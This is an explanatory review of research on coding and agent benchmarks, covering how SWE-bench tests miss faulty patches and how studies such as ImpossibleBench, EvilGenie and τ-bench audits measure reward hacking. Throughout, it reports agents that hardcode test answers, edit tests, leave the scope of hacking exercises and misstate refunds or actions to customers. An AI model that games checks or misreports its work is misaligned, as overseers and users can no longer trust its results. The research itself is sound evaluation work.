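Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR made the most direct check on these grades in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). They recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub, much as they would any contribution, and accepted each one or requested changes. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

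The researchers counted most patches that failed the tests as rejected without sending them to the maintainers. To check whether this was fair, they had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues. A valid patch had failed the tests on only one of those issues.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To measure the inconsistency, the researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of those they rejected were close to mergeable. Disagreement like this is normal. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers independently judging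 each one. All five agreed on only 118 patches.

METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

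Dividing by 0.68 makes sense only if reviewers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is real, but its size is less certain than the published standard error suggests, because that error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%.

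The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the issue but broke something else, or failed to fix the issue at all. Only the last two problems mean that broken code passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches merged than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly changed, but many more patches passed the tests and drew complaints only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. The headline finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches therefore overstates how often broken code passes the tests.

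The study also offers weak evidence that the gap is widening, though I think it is too weak to base a forecast on. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite.

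METR cautions that the results don't show that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on a contribution, although they knew that the patches had passed tests. METR made the review more lenient in one respect by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

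The review's largest limitation now is its age. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. METR's *Notes* up to mid-November 2026 include no repeat of the review with newer models. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a newer benchmark built on the same standard, with tasks and criteria from more than 20 open-source developers, but Cognition sells coding agents, so it is not a neutral judge.

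An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 harder tasks from two large open-source projects. The human versions had taken 1.3 hours on average and changed more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. The agent passed the hidden tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions in full and judged that none was ready to merge.

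Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems, but only one had a fault in its core function. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make them mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. Four patches are far too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate how a patch can do what the issue required and still need substantial work before it can be merged.

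### Code that does the wrong thing

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran more tests on 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed when fixing the issue. When the researchers ran all the developers' test files, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something. This is the firmest figure available, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and the researchers excluded failures that concerned only coding conventions.

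They then looked for faults that even the full test suite would miss. A language model compared each patch with the developer's fix and tried to write a test that one would pass and the other fail. It succeeded for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference in behavior isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right. They couldn't judge the other 51, because the issue didn't specify what the code should do where the patch and the developer's fix differed.

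One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Under a particular setting, creating a point with ordinary coordinates produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The developer corrected the way the library recognized imaginary numbers, whereas the agent switched off the check for them under that setting. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library now accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

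Wang and colleagues estimated from the sample that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average. This estimate counts none of the unsettled patches as wrong. If all of them were, about 31% of passing patches would be wrong.

These numbers also give a rough idea of how well the tests catch wrong patches. The three agents made 1,500 attempts, of which 623 failed the tests. If all 623 were wrong, the tests let through about 13% of the wrong patches. Hurried evaluators in the RLHF experiment accepted between 30% and 48% of wrong programs, although their task was very different. A test suite can therefore be much stricter than a human reviewer while a noticeable share of the code that passes is still faulty.

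*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for everyone's patches and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests (15.7%) were wrong. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both the x and y values were missing. An IBM agent's patch passed it but raised an error when only the x value was missing.

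The same team found that the grading software often misread the test logs. When a test's entry ran over two lines, for example, the software could record part of a comment as the test's name. Correcting these mistakes revealed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes, and the added tests brought the total to 169. The effect on the rankings was modest. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%.

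*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched much more aggressively for faulty passes. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote incorrect fixes that passed every test, and added more tests to catch them. The enlarged test suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, putting it in fifth place. The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches, so a low count of faulty passes may just mean that the search wasn't thorough.

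More tests can only lower the number of passes, and as Wu and colleagues point out, a newly rejected patch is faulty only if the new test expects the right result. GPT-5 could see the developer's fix and sometimes wrote tests that only a patch with the same quirks would pass. The researchers found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them. If they had dropped those tasks instead, there would have been 1,683 rejections, or about 15% of the passes.

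They also read 100 of the rejected patches and assigned every one to a type of error. Nearly half had faulty logic, and another 35 fixed only part of the problem. Classifying every patch is hard to reconcile with the experience of Wang and colleagues, who couldn't decide about two-thirds of the patches they inspected. In one of the team's own examples, 25 patches to the web framework Django passed a database password along without first converting it to text, which fails if somebody has entered the password as a number. That is a weakness, but whether the issue required a fix to handle it is debatable. I would treat 20% as the upper end of what this method supports.

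| Study | Passing patches examined | How the researchers checked them | Wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | All of the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Generated tests and inspection, extrapolated | 11.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, *UTBoost* | 584 on 26 tasks with weak tests | Generated tests | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents | Tests aimed at plausible wrong fixes | 19.8% |

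The 22% at the top of the range comes from the earliest of these studies, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), which examined one GPT-4 agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. It classed 12.5% of them as incorrect and another 9.8% as incomplete.

Faults also get past the people who decide what to merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests merged into the same projects. When they were merged, the pull requests that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the others.

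*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers only agents' attempts to make software faster. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the intended improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests to check, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show that the fix worked. SWE-bench avoids this problem by requiring some tests to fail before the fix.

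### Tests that reject sound code

Tests can also be too strict, and this seems to be the bigger problem on the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had tests or descriptions so flawed that even a capable person would find the task extremely difficult or impossible.

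In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for an issue in the code checker pylint import a function called "get_annotation". That name appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them, so agents that fixed it correctly still failed.

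Wu and colleagues caution that OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. The choice of cases partly explains why METR found only one wrongly rejected issue in 27. METR's few patches were not a random sample, and OpenAI examined the tasks whose tests were most likely to be at fault.

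Even if false rejections and false approvals leave the average score about right, faulty patches still get credit, and the score could favor a model that had memorized what the tests require. OpenAI found signs of such memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter named "edit_only" that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

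The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the developer's fix or details of the task description for at least some tasks, sometimes word for word. A memorized patch may work but, like a lucky success, it is poor evidence of how the model will do on the next task.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, but has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that a second audit found about 30% of the tasks broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found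 200 of them broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken.

The engineers and the agent review differed most on tests that were too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be low, because the filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, which are better at exposing overly strict tests than weak ones.

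Other checks found weak tests more often. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude, which found that lax tests were common. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplied an email address. In another, the tests required buggy behavior that the developers later fixed, so a correct solution would fail. When Yu and colleagues applied their *SWE-ABS* method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6 points on Verified.

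The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. OpenAI hasn't named a replacement. It advises developers to examine SWE-Bench Pro results carefully and wants experienced programmers to write new benchmarks instead of adapting old pull requests.

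## Do coding agents write for the tests instead of the specification?

Coding agents sometimes write code to satisfy the tests at the expense of the specification, the written description of what the program should do. Measured rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the instructions and whether code that follows the specification can pass the tests. Large programs that pass their visible tests can also fail because their parts don't work together.

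SWE-bench hides its tests, but developers often let an agent read the tests, run them and retry until they pass. The agent learns from each failure, so the code usually improves, but the tests are no longer an independent check. Suppose an agent submits ten wrong patches for one issue, each with a 13% chance of passing, which is very roughly the rate for SWE-bench Verified. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.87^{10}$, or about 75%. Real retries aren't independent and some produce a correct fix, so this overstates the risk from an honest agent, though it may understate the risk from one that reads the tests and writes code just to pass them.

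### How SpecBench measures the gap

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can overstate the quality of a program. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, and in each one an agent builds a complete piece of software. The smallest is a parser for JSON, a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code in the researchers' own version. The largest is an operating system kernel, at about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature each. The researchers then run held-out tests that combine the features, as a real user would. Their own version of each program passes both sets, so the tests are possible to satisfy. The measure is a simple subtraction:

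$$\text{gap} = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{held-out pass rate}$$

One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard database language. In SQL, SELECT picks out columns, JOIN links two tables, GROUP BY sorts rows into groups, and HAVING filters the groups. Suppose there are 20 visible tests, five for each feature, and 20 held-out queries such as "list the departments where the average salary is above $60,000", which needs all four. Four programs might score as follows (the numbers are invented):

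| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works together | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 0 points |
| Features work alone but often fail together | 19 (95%) | 9 (45%) | 50 points |
| Stores the answers to the visible tests | 20 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 100 points |
| Barely works at all | 4 (20%) | 2 (10%) | 10 points |

The second program is close to what agents actually wrote. One of their databases passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had brought in. The last program shows that a small gap between the visible and held-out pass rates doesn't mean the software is good.

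Zhao and colleagues carried out about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Pass rates on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but pass rates on the held-out tests varied widely. Models with higher scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between the two rates. But Claude Code's average gap was still 43 to 48 points, even though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the strongest models of its time.

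Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the researchers' own version. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The trend line fits loosely, with size accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R-squared = 0.21).

Program size may not be the whole cause of even that fifth, because the number of visible tests barely changes with size. The small tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test per 96 lines. The large ones average 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or one per 840 lines. The trend might be much flatter if the large programs had proportionally more visible tests. The programming language also varies with size, since most of the small programs are in Python and all the largest are in C or Go.

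### More attempts and more tests

Zhao and colleagues tried three search strategies, which are procedures for choosing which draft the agent should revise next. None reliably removed the gap, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on. This suggests that the gap is not only a sign of unfinished work, because more rounds of revision should then have closed it.

In one run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can execute. It was about 7,900 lines long and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In the same run, Codex also wrote a 2,900-line program that compiled nothing. This program recognized the test inputs and returned stored answers, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure ranked drafts by their visible score and kept the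 second program, though a person who had read both would surely have kept the first.

The researchers found something similar in an earlier study of code for graphics chips, which they include as an appendix. Agents tried to speed up small routines and saw only how fast each routine ran by itself. After ten rounds, the share of tasks with a faster routine was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share in which training a full model also became faster. After 100 rounds, the difference was 57.8 points. This too is weaker evidence of gaming than it looks, because a routine that takes up little of the total training time can become much faster without measurably speeding up training.

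Giving the agent visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Such tests seem to help an agent that could have made the features work together and had no reason to, but they can't supply that ability if the agent lacks it.

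### Gaming or ordinary bugs?

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, because a program that meets the specification would pass both sets of tests. But an honest programmer who is bad at joining parts would leave the same gap, so a gap shows that the program is faulty, not that the agent was gaming the tests.

The gap would grow quickly with the complexity of the program even if no agent took shortcuts. Say every feature works perfectly alone, but any given pair works together only 90% of the time. Four features form six pairs, so a query that depends on all of them succeeds with probability $0.9^6$, or 53%. With eight features there are 28 pairs, and the probability drops to 5%.

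The researchers' inspection of the programs supports this reading. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together or from unusual cases the agent had overlooked. The SQL program passed 35% of the held-out tests, but they write that "this is not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It was developed against a different set of tests, so it couldn't have been written to game SpecBench's visible ones. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from 61 held-out tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that reward hacking extends to software built under human guidance. It seems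 better evidence that a gap can arise without any gaming of the visible tests. Those 61 tests, a fifth of the held-out set for this task, also cover a requirement that the visible tests for individual features don't check.

The gap is useful to a customer, who may not care why a database fails, but the cause matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem. An agent that can't join the parts needs more skill or a better plan, and newer models will probably do better even if the tests stay the same. But if the agent is gaming the tests, newer models may only get better at gaming them.

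*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) makes almost the same comparison on much smaller programs. The researchers gave 154 hard competition problems to Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents could see, run and edit most of the tests, but the researchers held back up to ten per problem. Of the 462 solutions, 14 passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. The researchers read the code to find out why. Seven solutions were reward hacks, and three used a heuristic, a rough rule that gives the right answer only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

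Five of the seven hacks came from nine problems with faulty tests. On the 145 sound problems, nine solutions passed only the visible tests, and only two of those were hacks. Comparing pass rates on visible and held-out tests would also have missed some bad behavior on these problems. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones, and two of its three attempts to hardcode the expected answers failed even the visible tests. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that cheating doesn't cause most gaps on well-made problems.

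### Tests that contradict the specification

One way to separate gaming from incompetence is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing benchmark tasks so that they contradict the specification. For example, the specification might be for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. The agent's instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a faulty test. An agent that passes has therefore not followed its instructions, whereas one that is merely incompetent fails.

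The researchers built two versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the one-off version, they changed the expected result of a single test. In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added another that demanded a different result from the same code. They discarded altered tests that the developer's real fix could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. OpenAI's o3 passed 49% of the conflicting tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

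The 54% is the safer of GPT-5's two figures, because an agent has much less excuse for following a faulty test when two tests require incompatible results. In a large project, a single changed value can look like a real requirement missing from the issue, and an agent might follow it in good faith. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a faulty test as a way to keep older code working, and they couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task. Gabor and colleagues object that many developers would be glad to have an agent correct a wrong test. That's a fair point about developers, but the agents had instructions to report the problem instead.

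Agents cheated far less on small problems. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of one-off tasks made from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, although it also had no tools in those runs. The prompt's wording made a large difference on the puzzles. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting ones when told to implement the specification and pass all the tests, and 1% when told to stop if the tests were flawed. On SWE-bench tasks, switching from loose to strict instructions lowered its pass rate only from 66% to 54%.

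Zhong and colleagues also tested several changes to the set-up:

- **Retries.** Letting agents submit repeatedly raised their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. More of the passes were honest, and more were not.
- **Hidden tests.** When agents couldn't see the tests, passes on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.
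- **Read-only tests.** Agents could look at the tests but not change them. This restored performance on ordinary tasks and stopped edits to the tests, though agents could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.
- **A way out.** Agents could end the run by asking for human help. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

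The last result suggests that OpenAI's models took many of their shortcuts because they had no acceptable way to stop. Giving them one is easy, and it reduced ordinary performance by a fairly small amount.

EvilGenie unintentionally shows the same pattern, because nine of its problems are faulty. Some of them accept only one of several correct answers, so an honest program may fail. Codex wrote expected answers into its code on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. On the 145 sound problems, the rates were 0.7%, 2.1% and 0%. Cheating rates on impossible tasks therefore show what an agent does when it can't pass honestly, but are a poor guide to how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. They still matter in practice, since OpenAI's audits found many benchmark tasks with tests that reject correct code.

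### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested whether agents take shortcuts they don't need. The tasks involve several steps, such as cleaning data and training a small model on it, or searching service logs for the cause of a fault. Each task can be solved honestly, but an agent can also find the answers in a neighboring file, invent the output of a skipped step, or change how the software measures its result. Thaman graded the answers on hidden data and separately applied fixed rules to the logs to detect shortcuts, so a run could be marked both correct and dishonest. A manual check of 100 runs found that the rules had raised three false alarms and missed no shortcuts.

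Shortcuts were much less common than on the impossible tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took none, o3 took them in 11.8% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate of the 13 models, at 13.9%. Some of the cases are debatable. In one, o3 was supposed to search a large log, but found a file that already listed the answers and copied them. The instructions didn't prohibit using the file, and a human analyst might have seen nothing wrong with doing so.

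When Thaman made the tasks harder to complete honestly and left the shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second increase is too small to mean much alone, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models. Avoiding shortcuts on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid them on hard ones.

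Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form. This is likely because the two benchmarks count different things. In Zhong's, an agent passes an impossible task only if its shortcut works and the rest of its code is right, which is easier on an easy task. Thaman's rules also count shortcuts that fail. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for separating attempts from successes, since an agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another has still tried to cheat.

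Rates in Thaman's study also jumped when the sequence of tasks first included a step graded on hidden data, which the agent couldn't check for itself. Hiding tests makes it harder for a shortcut to succeed, but an agent that can't tell whether its work is right may be more likely to fake it. The evidence is only suggestive, because longer sequences are also harder in other ways.

Thaman closed off the shortcuts by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and checking that each step had really happened. The average rate of shortcut use fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same (83.2% before, 82.8% after).

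*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a much higher rate for newer agents. Its machine-learning tasks contain known shortcuts that raise the score without producing a valid result, and the researchers judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed validity reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results that they had recognized as invalid. The planted shortcuts are presumably easier to find than those in real tasks, so the 57.1% figure reflects how agents behave when they find a shortcut more than how often they find one.

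### Cheating rates in late 2026

The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table also includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

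| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates vary widely, even within one company. They also cover more than writing code for the tests, because Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, which a programmer might call carelessness. The rates therefore can't be compared with Thaman's to show whether models have improved.

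Anthropic's newer models seem to cheat less on fixed tests. Gabor and colleagues cite the company's own results, in which an automated classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs on coding tasks prone to reward hacking, compared with 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a similar decline among Anthropic's reasoning models on EvilGenie, but no clear trend across all developers. They also warn that models may now cheat on harder tasks instead, having learned to solve the old ones honestly. Thaman's results on harder variants make this a serious possibility.

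Cheating remained common on difficult security work in mid-2026. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models hacking exercises that required finding a secret string of characters. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reported rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. The string is the same whether or not the model cheated, so AISI used an AI monitor to read the logs. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

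How often a model cheats can also depend heavily on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' earlier submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. On a new problem with no submissions to see, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

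## Can an agent reach the right end state by breaking the rules?

An agent can reach the right end state while breaking the rules, and this happens often in tests of customer service and similar work. Estimates of the share of successful runs that broke rules ("corrupt successes") range from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. The range is wide mainly because researchers differ on what counts as a violation, and some count things that no customer would notice. These agents mostly skipped a step or told somebody something untrue, and few seem to have been gaming a test, as some coding agents do.

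### How τ-bench grades a run

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench and its successors. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent being tested has tools for looking up and changing records, and a written policy to follow. When the conversation ends, the grading software compares the database with the correct end state and checks that the agent's replies included any information the task required. The run passes if both are right, however the agent got there.

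The designers knew that checking the final state of the database was incomplete. They gave the example of an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation but still leaves the database as it should be. They suggested also using AI to check whether the agent had followed the rules.

They also introduced a measure of reliability, Pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at the same task. (The similar-looking Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.) If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

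$$\text{Pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on three of four attempts scores 75% on Pass^1, 50% on Pass^2 and zero on Pass^4. The stricter versions are more relevant to a company that handles the same kind of request thousands of times.

### Four checks on one refund

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench and graded each conversation a second time. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, sorts an agent's actions into reading (looking something up), writing (changing a record) and communicating (sending the customer a message). It counts messages as actions because an agent can make every tool call correctly and still misinform the customer. Four checks then compare what the agent did and said with the policy and the records, and what it said with what it did.

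Suppose a customer wants to cancel a $300 ticket bought ten hours ago. The airline gives full refunds within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must get a clear yes before cancelling. The agent looks up the booking, then tells the customer that the refund window is 48 hours and that the refund will be $280. It cancels without waiting for a reply, and the system returns $300 to the customer's card. The agent then says it has emailed a receipt, although it never used the email tool.

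| Check | What it compares | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Policy and actions | The agent cancelled before the customer agreed |
| Policy faithfulness | Policy and statements | It said 48 hours instead of 24 |
| Execution consistency | Claims and actions | It claimed to have sent a receipt |
| Data faithfulness | Records and statements | It said $280 when the records showed $300 |

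The booking and the refund are both correct, so an evaluator who checked only the database would pass this run. The wrong deadline does no harm today, but the customer might rely on it next time.

Cao and colleagues add two more checks, on whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every question. Each check gives a 1 or a 0, and they multiply the original score by all six:

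$$\text{gated success} = \text{success} \times I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_6$$

A single violation therefore disqualifies a run that reached the right end state, which is a demanding standard even for a careful agent. If an agent passed each of the six checks 95% of the time, and the checks were independent, only $0.95^6$, or 74%, of its runs would be free of violations.

### What the checks did to the scores

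The three models were GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all from 2025. Each made four attempts at every task, and GPT-5 judged the conversations.

| Model and domain | Success rate | After the checks | Corrupt share of successes | Pass^4 | Pass^4 after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
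| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

In retail, Mistral led Kimi by 7 points on the original score but trailed it by 11 after the checks. GPT-5 came first on both scores, but its violations added up across the six checks. It failed each check in at most 17% of its retail runs, yet 27% of its retail successes had at least one violation.

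Some of the violations were serious. One customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member in the airline's loyalty scheme. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human. The run passed because GPT-5 had looked up the account and changed nothing in the database. In another run, Kimi booked the right flight but told the customer one leg left at 5 PM, when it left at 11 PM. It also put a $2,580 refund on a gift card without asking, after the system had rejected the payment method the customer chose. Mistral charged a customer $209 after agreeing on $69.

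The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. Missed violations are a bigger uncertainty, because the published checks cover only violations that the judge reported. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, so any blind spot that the agent and judge shared would have made GPT-5 look better than it was.

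### When the benchmark is wrong

Some of the supposed successes resulted from flaws in the benchmark. In one airline task, a simulated customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused, and also refused to change the flight or add insurance. It then offered to book a new flight, which the policy allows. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking.

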